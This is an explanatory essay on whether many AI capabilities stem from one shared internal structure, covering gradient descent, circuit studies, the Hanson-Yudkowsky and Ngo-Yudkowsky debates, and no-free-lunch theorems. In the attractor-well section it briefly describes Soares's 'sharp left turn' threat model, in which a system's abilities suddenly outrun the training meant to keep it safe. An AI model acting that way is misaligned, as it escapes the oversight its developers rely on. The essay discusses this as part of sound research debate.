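# Do Many Capabilities Come from One Shared Structure? The Evidence from Neural Networks

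## What would it mean for capabilities to cluster?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has a capability when it performs well on some class of tasks, such as translating French or proving theorems. According to the clustering hypothesis, a system that becomes good at one demanding kind of task will usually be good, or nearly good, at many others, because some of the same internal structure serves them all. Under the rival hypothesis, broad ability is a large collection of separate skills that happen to be in the same system. The dispute matters because people who forecast AI progress or worry about its risks often use what a system can do now to predict what it could do after a little more training.

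### How a neural network acquires its abilities

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units called neurons, which are loosely modelled on brain cells. Each neuron multiplies each signal from the previous layer by the strength of the connection, adds up the products, and passes on a result. These connection strengths are the network's weights, and they make up nearly all of its parameters, the numbers that training can adjust. Large language models have billions of them. Information changes form as it moves through the layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an image network whose first layers detect edges and basic shapes and whose deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. A pattern of internal activity that encodes a piece of information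 is called a representation.

The network learns its edge detectors during training, without anyone programming them. It starts with random weights and processes an example, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output was from the right one. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, then moves it slightly that way. A weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. This is called gradient descent, and developers repeat it over billions or trillions of examples. A language model's long first stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. Developers then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check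 the answer, so developers can base the reward on that check.

This procedure doesn't specify a method for doing any task. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, points out that the code engineers can read is the code that tunes the numbers, not the AI itself. If a network plays chess and writes essays, its makers therefore can't look up in a design whether it uses the same machinery for both, and have to examine the network's internals to find out.

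For very simple behaviour they can sometimes do this completely. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) trained small language models with most of their weights forced to zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The researchers found a circuit for this, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The circuit detects the opening mark, classifies it, looks back past the text in between and copies the type to the end. It still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections. Switching parts off to see which abilities suffer is called ablation. These models were far smaller than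 commercial ones, and much of their computation remained unexplained.

### Mind-space, and the claim stated precisely

Discussions of clustering often use a spatial picture of mind-space, the set of all possible designs for a system that thinks or solves problems. The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about the structure of this space in 1984. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) takes it to include animals on Earth, extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every form of AI that people might build. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats all minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many. In this picture, two capabilities cluster if the designs good at one lie in much the same region as the designs good at the other.

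Capabilities cannot cluster in every possible mind. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, points out that any statement about all the minds that a trillion bits can specify has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Counterexamples are easy to construct. For example, a large enough table of stored answers could pass any finite chemistry exam and do nothing else.

Capabilities cluster if, among the systems that training is likely to find and that do task A well, most also do B, C and D well, or need only small changes to do so. This is a claim about probabilities, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies the training process, the tasks and how small a change must be. The size of a change is best measured by comparison with training a new network: if a network that does A can learn B with a hundredth of the examples that a new network would need,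 A and B are close. The training process raises a harder problem. A language model trained on much of the public internet has already seen chess, chemistry and sales talk, so we would expect it to manage all three whether or not they share any structure. The informative cases are those in which B was missing from the training, or in which researchers can examine the inside of the network.

### How far does the red car go?

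The best-known illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in a 2021 dialogue with Ngo. He argued that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars but isn't a few changes away from one that drives blue cars, because the patterns that gradient descent finds for red cars will be very close to those needed for blue cars. The system therefore gains the second ability whether or not anyone wants it to. A developer could perhaps train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but the clustering claim is about ability, and a system that refuses to do something may still be able to do it.

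A network may not learn that paint is irrelevant to steering, even though this is obvious to people. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well, using a paddle to bat a ball at bricks. When researchers moved the paddle up or down by a few pixels, a change that would hardly affect a human player, the network's performance collapsed. It had apparently learned particular arrangements of pixels and no general concept of a paddle. A driving network that had only ever seen red bonnets might similarly come to rely on redness. Whether skill at driving red cars carries over to blue ones therefore has to be tested, though Yudkowsky's expectation seems right if the training is varied enough.

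*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes how IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves. Many had expected that a machine would need all the abilities that the computer scientist Allen Newell said in 1973 chess demands of people: planning, evaluation, search and several varieties of learning. Neither Deep Blue nor the knowledge behind it carried over to anything except similar board games. Chollet argues that humans use general abilities in chess because they have no other way to become good at it, whereas a machine can take a shortcut. However, Deep Blue was built by hand, and the clustering claim is about what *training* finds. The case therefore shows that a narrow route to high skill exists, but not how often gradient descent would take it.

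Most of the argument about risk concerns two tasks, proving theorems and persuading people, which have almost no subject matter in common. Yudkowsky maintains that people underrate what the tasks share because nobody yet understands what the mind does when it proves a theorem. Ngo thinks a system could go far beyond human level in mathematics without acquiring aims in the outside world. The car example shows that some tasks with different descriptions are the same task underneath, but it cannot settle this dispute, which is over how many such tasks there are.

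### What the tasks might have in common

The question is difficult partly because "sharing structure" can mean quite different things. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere and avoid the rush hour.

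If they both move to another town, Beth's map becomes useless, because the knowledge it stored served many errands but only in the old town. Her procedure for tracing a path on a map still works, but she needs a map to use it on. She most needs the ability to make a new map quickly, which is an ability to learn. Chess and biology share hardly any knowledge, but they may share a procedure, such as working out the consequences of a supposition before acting on it. A system that knew neither subject might still learn both quickly.

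Chollet's paper is largely about this last ability and how easily people confuse it with skill. He imagines a program that stores a huge list of game situations, each with a suitable action, and responds to any new situation by looking up the most similar one. Given unlimited data, such a program can master any video game. Adding entries raises its score but doesn't help it handle situations very different from those on the list. Developers can therefore produce skill without this ability, either with data or by building in their own knowledge of the task. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play in the team game Dota 2 and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

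Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience to the tasks. His formal version separates the learner from the "skill program" that it produces for a given task, and the test runs only the finished program. One can therefore infer little about the learner from a high score without also knowing its prior knowledge and experience. Chollet thought that the deep networks of 2019 generalised only close to their training data. That judgement concerned much weaker systems than today's, and one can reject it and still keep the distinction between learner and program.

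### Four versions of the claim

The claim that capabilities cluster can mean anything from a pattern in test results to a theory of thought. To separate these meanings, suppose that several laboratories train networks to add numbers and to translate French.

*Score correlation* is the weakest version. It means that systems that do better on one task tend to do better on others. Suppose rich laboratories buy plenty of data for both arithmetic and translation, and poor ones buy little for either. The systems that are best at arithmetic will then also be best at translation, because both scores depend on the laboratory's budget. But more French data wouldn't improve a system's arithmetic, and a system trained without arithmetic data would translate just as well. Chollet makes a related point about sport, where results in running, swimming and sit-ups would all correlate and yield a general factor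 of "fitness", a single statistical dimension, although fitness arises from many interdependent things rather than one.

*Transfer* means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another kind that was not part of the training. Suppose a laboratory trains a network only on French texts and finds that it can add, because some of the texts were invoices and the network had to learn addition to predict their totals. The improvement is real. But the network still translates novels well after a researcher ablates the neurons that do the adding, and it can still add after the researcher ablates the French vocabulary, so the same training has produced two separate mechanisms.

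*Shared mechanism* is the claim that the same internal parts causally contribute to many different tasks. Suppose a third laboratory finds a component whose removal ruins both addition and translation. The component retrieves items from earlier in the text, such as a digit for addition or a noun for translation. The two tasks share this retrieval step, but the parts that do the adding are unrelated to the parts that do the translating.

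*Common core*, the strongest version, is the claim that one compact way of thinking underlies most hard tasks and that any strong enough training process tends to find it. The invented networks would qualify only if they used the same reasoning machinery for addition, translation and a great many untested tasks. That machinery would have to be a procedure or an ability to learn, not just a shared store of facts.

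The versions are ordered by how much they assert, but a stronger version does not always imply the weaker ones. Two tasks may share a mechanism without useful transfer if they use the same neurons but training on one damages performance on the other. Shared neurons are also only weak evidence that two tasks have anything interesting in common, because most neurons in ordinary networks seem to perform many distinct functions, as OpenAI notes. And if every network in a comparison has the same shared part to the same degree, that part will not show up in the correlation of their scores.

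The common core also combines a claim about tasks inside one network with a claim about different networks resembling one another. The two are easy to confuse. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (2026), for example, lists the convergence of separate models' representations among the findings that have inspired work on single models for every kind of input. But either claim could be true without the other. Every laboratory's network might learn the same thousands of separate tricks because those tricks work everywhere, or each might learn a different unified way of reasoning.

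### The patchwork view

On the rival account, the patchwork view, broad ability is a large collection of separately learned skills, facts and rules of thumb. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the human mind in similar terms in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Mitchell distinguishes approximate retrieval of memorised text, a large stock of detailed but brittle shortcuts, and robust internal models of the world. The patchwork view can draw on the first two, so someone who holds it today need not claim that networks only memorise. In an early example of a shortcut, a network learned to classify skin lesions as malignant when the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in its training photographs of malignant lesions.

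*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The researchers replaced the activity of individual components with activity recorded from a different sum, and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. Only about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, some 1.5 per cent, were necessary. Most of these responded to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron, for example, became active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Many such neurons together single out 158. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a general method, like the column subtraction that children learn, or recall of each sum from memory.

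A heuristic in this sense is a cue that helps to predict the model's answer but would give wrong answers if applied everywhere. "The larger number is the larger quantity" works for 5 km against 3 km but fails for 500 m against 3 km. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the approach to such comparisons, but cautions that its simplified account does not uniquely identify the computation inside the model. In the arithmetic result, roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each of the four operations were unique to that operation, so more than half were also important for at least one other.

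A collection of separate tricks could produce the smooth improvement that developers see as they enlarge their models. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) describes a model in which knowledge and skill come in indivisible pieces, called quanta, a few of which are useful very often and most very rarely. If the piece ranked k in usefulness comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), with α positive, then a network that has learned the first n pieces still fails on the rest, and their total frequency shrinks roughly as n^−α. This is a power law, the same smooth shape that developers observe as larger networks learn more of the pieces, even though each piece is learned in a jump.

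The model does not fix the size of a piece. A general method of reasoning could itself be one quantum, near the top of the list because so many problems require it. Pieces may also build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that contain them. A defender of the patchwork view can therefore accept all of the score correlation, and a fair amount of transfer and shared machinery, while denying that the reusable pieces amount to a single way of thinking. If the defender is right, a system should be competent only at tasks covered by its training data or by combinations of what it learned there. A system with a common core would also be competent at some tasks that nothing in its training had prepared it for.

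## Why do some expect one core ability behind many tasks?

The dispute between the common core and the patchwork view took much of its present shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that its makers would leave the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts under their nickname for such a burst, "foom". Their answers depended largely on what each thought intelligence was made of. If a few general principles account for most of it, a small team might find the last of them and pull far ahead, but no single discovery would give a team such a lead if intelligence consists of thousands of separate parts.

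Hanson reasoned from the history of tools. The engineer Douglas Engelbart understood very early that people could use computers to build better computers, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically more productive than its rivals. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He expected the same of minds, so he thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff enter facts about the world into a database by hand for a program to reason from.

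Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights were missing, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the two men's predictions. He compared a machine with human-like skill in only one field to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Deep Blue had shown that inhuman, specialised skill was possible in chess. He thought biology research was different because it requires new hypotheses and long-range plans, and a machine capable of those could also learn many other jobs.

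Yudkowsky gave a shorter argument in 2021 (Ngo and Yudkowsky). People have a visual cortex for sight and a cerebellar cortex for coordinating movement, but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars, so whatever they use to do it must have evolved for something else. Yudkowsky remembered using this argument against Hanson in the original debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the book did not find it, though the toaster comparison makes a related point.

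### Hanson's toolbox

Hanson can explain the missing car cortex without a common core. In *General Evolvable Brains* he starts from single-celled organisms, some of which can live on many different foods because they carry far more enzymes than any one environment requires. The surplus uses up resources, but it makes it easy for blind evolution to find new combinations. In his toy example, random changes to a circuit of logic gates produce new functions much more readily when the circuit has sixteen gates than when it has only the four that the job strictly needs.

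A brain could be general in the same way, with a very large set of mental modules and some simple means of searching for useful ways to connect them. People who design cars would be connecting old modules in a new pattern, and culture would teach the next generation which patterns work. If so, we should expect to find no car cortex. Yudkowsky's observation therefore counts against a cruder theory than Hanson's, in which every task has its own module. One could object that a procedure for finding the right combination for almost any task is itself a core ability. The disagreement is then about how much of the brain's generality comes from the search and how much from the tools. Hanson attributes most of it to the tools. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

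The word "module" is also ambiguous, because a module can be built in or learned. Notes by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, record Hanson's belief that the brain has many modules with differing structures. They also describe a rival possibility, that a small set of learning algorithms could produce all the complexity of a very capable AI. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* makes the same distinction for brains, between modules that the genome specifies and modules that a general learning system acquires during life. In a neural network, gradient descent forms whatever modules there are. Hanson could therefore be right that the finished mind is mostly a collection of tools, even if he is wrong that engineers must collect them one by one.

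### Deep and shallow patterns

The September 2021 dialogue moved the argument to networks that people could test. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, hoped that AI systems could help make AI safe before they became dangerous themselves. For that to work, a system would have to be good at science without having the other abilities that would make it dangerous.

Yudkowsky argued that humans prove theorems by reusing the reasoning their ancestors used to chip handaxes and deal with one another. He called the reusable part a deep problem-solving pattern, and thought that a system that used it to prove theorems would also be close to making tools and manipulating people. A shallow pattern works only on cases that resemble the training data. Yudkowsky proposed, and Ngo roughly accepted, testing for one by checking whether the system fails on an example slightly outside that data. To illustrate this,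 Yudkowsky wanted a model that could predict the answer to 27 × 18 but couldn't give the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18. He conceded that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown that those two abilities are very close together.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, did not fit neatly with anyone's view. Yudkowsky described it as an interaction between huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns. He also counted it as evidence against Hanson's view, because it had a simpler architecture and generalised further than even he had argued for. Ngo agreed about Hanson but also concluded that GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks while hardly pursuing goals at all. If Yudkowsky's description was right, GPT-3 was broad without being deep, so one cannot infer a common core from breadth alone.

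Ngo imagined a superhuman mathematician that might also understand some of the sciences, but little else. He noted that evolution had hardly selected human brains for science, so it should be easier to build a machine that equals Einstein at science than one that equals the best humans at what they evolved to do, such as gaining power. He also expected systems to lack abilities that nobody had trained. An agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days might reason well over that span but not over a week, because it lacked long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that Transformer-XL, a language model, had, as he recalled, trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or word fragments) and then coped with about 4,000. This tenfold extension did not surprise Ngo, and Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by a hundredfold one.

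Yudkowsky conceded that, under his model of intelligence, a shallow system might prove a theorem a little beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, by memorising many proof patterns and searching very widely. He thought scientific ability was harder to isolate, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to distinguish between them, which is already a kind of planning. So the two men mostly disagreed about how far a single ability can be improved before the machinery behind it starts to support other abilities.

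Yudkowsky could not say what the deep patterns are, and this is the weak point in his case. When Ngo asked, he answered that he had never had much luck explaining them, and repeated his point that ignorance makes people underrate what tasks share. Ngo described an opposite bias: people who don't know the mechanisms behind different abilities tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that any mind able to see could also hear. Both biases seem real. Without some knowledge of the mechanisms, we can't tell which is larger, so the appeal to ignorance can't support either side.

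Ngo only partly accepts the patchwork view. In a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he said that memorised heuristics can be enough for a system in a narrow domain, but that it needs something more when its tasks are very varied, very long, or come with little data. He also suggested that explicit reasoning may be another type of pattern matching, applied to justifications. If so, deep and shallow patterns are two ends of a scale, and a network could move gradually along it during training.

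### The attractor well

Soares (2022), a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave a reason to expect training to find deep patterns, if they exist. He pictures good capabilities as an attractor well, a hollow in the landscape of possible systems into which training tends to pull systems from many starting points. He thinks this happens because many different training tasks reward the same accurate and useful ways of thinking. A network that has to predict chemical reactions, repair programs and negotiate prices will do all three better if it adjusts its beliefs to the evidence and works backwards from its goals. When it has a bad habit of thought, its predictions go wrong and gradient descent pushes against the habit. Soares compares the structure behind these ways of thinking to the laws of arithmetic, which are few and simple but underlie endless facts about counting and sharing out apples. In an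 exchange published with Bensinger and Yudkowsky, the investor Jaan Tallinn summarised Yudkowsky's similar picture as a "pit of generality". Soares adds that nothing in the well determines what a system will aim at. This is the basis for his warning of a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly outrun the training meant to keep it safe.

The argument assumes that hard tasks have a common structure and that a network trained on them will learn it. Arithmetic shows that the second assumption does not follow from the first. The laws of addition are very simple, but the language models that Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined had learned a collection of numerical cues instead of a general method. A defender of the argument can answer that cues were good enough for short sums, and that harder and more varied training would have forced the models towards a method. This is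 reasonable, but the claim then depends on how hard and varied the training must be, which Soares does not specify. He also says that a system can do impressive things without reasoning in an especially lawful way, as humans do when they outperform chimpanzees at an enormous range of skills. A very capable system could therefore still rely heavily on its own shortcuts.

Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, goes further than Soares and argues that general intelligence is all or nothing. He compares it to Turing-completeness and to probability theory. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory, and a system that falls just short has limits that extra speed can't remove. In probability theory, a few simple requirements on sound reasoning under uncertainty lead to a single set of rules. Similarly,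 he thinks, a mind either can model any environment it meets or it can't, and there may be only one way to do it.

On this theory, a language model might not be generally intelligent. Ruthenis imagines a tree of ready-made modules, with "learn the name of a variable" at the bottom, "solve an equation" above it, and "do mathematical reasoning" above that. If a prompt assigns the value −1 to a nonsense word and asks for three plus that word, the model puts the word into an existing slot for variable names and answers 2. In this picture, the model can adapt only in ways that training has prepared, and it cannot make a new module.

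Ruthenis acknowledges that this is difficult to check. The general component might at first be small and seldom used, so the system would change internally before its abilities visibly jumped. He grants that for most of the range between gibberish and world domination, an observer could not tell which kind of system it was. The theory therefore rests on the analogies, which are too weak to support it. Turing-completeness is a low bar, as he says himself, and many very simple systems meet it without being good at anything, because it places no limit on how long they take. In practice, it matters more how quickly and with how few resources a system can master something new, and that varies by degrees. Soares and Yudkowsky seem to agree, since they write in the supplement to their book If Anyone Builds It that generality "isn't all-or-nothing" and that nobody has a mature formal theory of it.

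### The argument from human evolution

Behind all these versions stands one piece of evidence, the human species. Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' brains for problems such as finding food, making simple tools and living with one another. They seldom faced an engineering problem harder than a spear.
2. Humans nevertheless prove theorems and design cars, and in their machines they fly faster than a diving falcon and go deeper than a sperm whale.
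3. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only a few million years ago. The human brain is about three times the size one would expect in a primate of our build, and its gross anatomy is still much like a chimpanzee's. Evolution had neither the time nor the occasion to add special machinery for each modern skill.
4. So the machinery that served the old problems also serves the new ones.
5. Natural selection found that machinery without understanding or foresight, by keeping what worked. Gradient descent also keeps what works.
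6. So strong enough training on hard, varied tasks will probably find machinery that serves many tasks outside the training.

The first four steps are fairly secure, as long as "machinery" can include a large toolbox and an ability to learn. The jump to the sixth step is much less secure. In 2008 Yudkowsky himself wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence. He allowed that many small changes might have produced the gap, and that the comparison might not apply to AI.

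Humans are also a single example. They prove that such a design exists and that blind search can reach it, but not how often it does. Animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years before any of them did science, so a sceptic can use the same history to argue that the design is hard to find. Yudkowsky replies that evolution went from primate brains to human ones in a short time, with modest changes in size and no visible sign of diminishing returns, which would be strange if each new ability had required its own long search.

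A subtler objection is that we could not have observed anything but reuse. Our ancestors did not leave more children by proving theorems, so any species in our position that proves them must be using abilities that evolved for other purposes. It will find reuse in its own history whether reuse is the usual route to mathematics or a rare one. Some of the evidence survives, because a creature with no ability evolved for mathematics might never have done mathematics at all, let alone mathematics, law and aeronautics with the same brain. But the human case doesn't let us compare reuse with other routes. Engineers can train a machine directly on theorems, as evolution never did with us, and our history doesn't show whether that machine would reuse anything.

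Hanson's main objection is that culture made the difference. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after the two debated in person in 2011, he argues that humans pulled ahead by accumulating insights, thanks to language, free hands and wider travels. He says culture brings little benefit until a species has enough support for it, and a great deal after that, so a small difference in brains could lead to an enormous difference in results. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a parable about two observers who have never seen intelligence before, leaves the cause open. One observer suggests several explanations, including that learning compounds during childhood or that "a single missing gear" separates walking from flying, and admits that they are hard to untangle. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees can't work as scientists even when surrounded by human culture. Hanson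 answered that they can't hold simple jobs either, although they seem clever enough for some, and that most animals refuse to take orders.

The objection from culture is compatible with general ability, because a brain that can learn chemistry or contract law from other people is learning things its ancestors never encountered. According to the objection, though, the skill comes largely from other people. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not design a car. If most human competence is knowledge passed down by others, then premise 4 supports a general ability to learn, but gives much less support to a compact way of thinking that produces the competence by itself.

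Evolution and gradient descent also differ in a way that matters for premise 5. Ngo pointed out in the dialogue that genes carry very little of what parents know, so every child has to learn it again, and natural selection had to favour brains that learn well. A network keeps what it learns in its weights throughout training, so it is not under that pressure. Yudkowsky agreed, and later called this genetic bottleneck a reason why humans generalise. Premise 5 therefore seems weakest at the point where the argument relies on it.

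Quintin Pope made a related objection in 2023. As Steven Byrnes summarises it in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), humans pass on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals, and our species rose rapidly because it crossed that gap. Language models already resemble humans in this, so Pope sees no reason to expect AI to make a similar jump later. Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. But he argues that cumulative progress requires people to generate and transmit ideas, to select the good ones, and to build on those without limit, and he thinks Pope accounts only for the first. In his example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data and nobody to mark their work. They can sense which ideas fit together, and that sense improves with use. When Byrnes wrote, AI systems could already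 do something similar where a program can check the answer, as in chess or formal proof. But publicly available models could accumulate what they worked out only within the text they were processing, or when their developers retrained them.

Byrnes's three-part process is a better candidate for a common core than anything Yudkowsky offered in the dialogue, because it is specific enough to look for. The same cycle works in both seventeenth-century physics and modern biotechnology. But a scientific community can also carry out this process, even if each member is good at only one thing.

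### Generality without a general system

The engineer Eric Drexler based an account of advanced AI on that possibility in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He calls this account comprehensive AI services. People want translations, proofs, circuit designs and diagnoses, each with its own inputs, outputs and standard of success. A specialised system can meet each need, and its makers can test it against that standard. When a new need appears, a service that automates AI development produces a system to meet it. The collection is fully general because it can extend itself to any task, even though each system in it is specialised.

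Drexler's case is stronger than it may look because he can accept most of what Soares says. Services may share a lot of knowledge, since a good translator has to know a lot about the world, and there may be a powerful general method of learning. Drexler only needs that method to remain separate from the systems it produces, much as Chollet separates the learner from the skill program. If it does, then even if AI as a whole can do every task, it doesn't follow that any single system can.

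The main reply is that one system would be more efficient than many separate ones trying to cooperate. Ngo told Filan that he would expect it to be much more efficient, because training works very well when one feedback signal adjusts a whole system at once and all its parts learn to work together. Some jobs are also hard to divide. Yudkowsky's biologist needs hypotheses, plans and abstractions together, and would lose time passing each of them to a different service. However, companies and laboratories divide such work among specialists every day. Which arrangement is better depends on whether making one system broad reduces efficiency more than coordinating several does, and one can't settle that by thinking about the nature of intelligence.

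### How the predictions have fared

So far, developers have mostly sold a single language model as translator, programmer and tutor, whereas Drexler's work suggested a separate product for each. He could reply that many copies of one model, each with a bounded job, still work as a set of services. That fairly describes how people use the models, but the abilities are all in one set of weights.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which covers events up to OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, gives Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would fail, but he had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a roughly human-level mind, while Hanson correctly expected progress to depend on enormous amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky could also cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human players of the board game Go in 2017 without studying any human games. Hanson could cite language models,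 since they learn from a large share of everything people have written. Readers disputed these scores in the comments, and one objected that on Hanson's theory deep learning should not have worked at all, because each skill would have needed its own engineering.

That objection seems right about how people would *build* general systems. Nobody wrote a translation module or a law module for GPT-4, and a simple, uniform network learned both. Yudkowsky came closer on this point but also fell short. In the exchange with Tallinn, he acknowledged that deep learning had generalised "much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. Hanson's view is more plausible as an account of what such a system consists of after training. A network that learned from most of human writing may well be broad because the writing was, and may contain thousands of tools acquired through gradient descent.

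Yudkowsky also suspected in 2021 that developers would not reach true general intelligence by enlarging models like GPT-3 alone. This has not been properly tested, because developers also added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The resulting systems are far more capable than GPT-3, so either the new training brought out deeper patterns or shallow patterns can achieve much more than he believed.

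Ngo imagined a superhuman mathematician that understood mathematics and perhaps a few sciences. AI systems have partly achieved this by proving conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades, which is more than Yudkowsky was prepared to promise for a shallow theorem-prover. But many of these proofs came from models that can also write software and converse on any subject, because their developers trained them on nearly everything. Hardly anyone has tried to build an equally skilled system limited to the fields Ngo had in mind, so nobody knows whether it would also develop those other abilities.

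## Does theory give a reason to expect shared structure?

Soares's attractor well exists only if hard tasks share a structure and training tends to find it. Several mathematical results bear on these two conditions. The best known seems at first to rule out any general method.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, compared methods of searching for a good answer. In their setting there is a finite set X of possible answers and a finite set Y of possible scores, and a problem is a function f that gives each answer a score. A search method tries one answer at a time and uses the scores so far to choose the next. For any two methods a₁ and a₂ and any number of steps m, they proved that

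Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where d is the list of scores found in the first m steps, and the sum runs over every possible problem. So on average over all problems no method beats another, or even beats choosing at random.

A small example shows why. Suppose three boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, giving eight possible arrangements, and the aim is to find a 1. One method opens the boxes from left to right. Another opens the middle box first, then the left box if it found a 0 or the right box if it found a 1. With either method, the first two boxes show each of the four possible results (00, 01, 10 and 11) in exactly two of the eight arrangements. An unopened box is equally likely to hold either digit whatever the opened boxes held, so using earlier results to choose the next box doesn't improve the chance of finding a 1.

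Similar theorems hold for learning from examples. Scientists often choose between learning methods by holding back some data and keeping the method that predicts it best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that keeping the *worst* method works just as well over all possible problems. Nobody would act on this, because nobody believes that the problems we meet are a fair sample of all possible ones. Wolpert doesn't believe it either, and treats the uniform average as a mathematical tool. If P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f, the expected performance of a method a is

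Σ_f P(f) × (performance of a on f)

so a method does well when it suits the problems that actually occur.

The theorem's conditions are also very strict. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes a sharpened version for a set of equally likely problems. All methods perform equally on such a set only if shuffling the scores among the answers to any problem, in any way, produces another problem in the set. Real families of problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, neighbouring points on a map of a hillside have similar heights, but shuffling the heights produces noise rather than another hillside.

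This removes the objection to general methods but doesn't support them. As Wolpert stresses, the fact that real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't tell us which method suits them. To know that, we would have to know what the problems have in common.

The theorems still appear in arguments against general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use them to argue that no system can be good at everything computable. They add that resources are finite, so a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks has less for each. They also report a reply by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who hold that the brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time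 and attention, and handle only a small fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but the clustering claim is only about that small fraction. The argument from energy also assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with the next, which is the point in dispute. Goldfeder and colleagues do not fully hold to this assumption, since they recommend models of the world for carrying skill over to new tasks.

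### Simple data, simple learners

Simplicity is one property that real problems may share. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure it by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of data x is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that produces x. A string that repeats "01" five hundred times has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A thousand coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the list of results. For a random string of n bits, the chance that some program of n − k bits or fewer produces it is at most 2^(1−k). So fewer than one random string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

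Nearly all the problems in the no-free-lunch average are random in this way, so no learner can predict their unseen labels better than chance. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in several real datasets, most became far shorter than random labels could have.

They then tested whether networks have a matching bias. Convolutional networks are designed for images, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They took tables of data, such as clicks on advertisements and airline delays, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on the pictures. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures had no special relation to each other, yet the networks predicted new cases well. A mathematical guarantee based only on the simplicity of what the networks had learned accounted for most of that performance.

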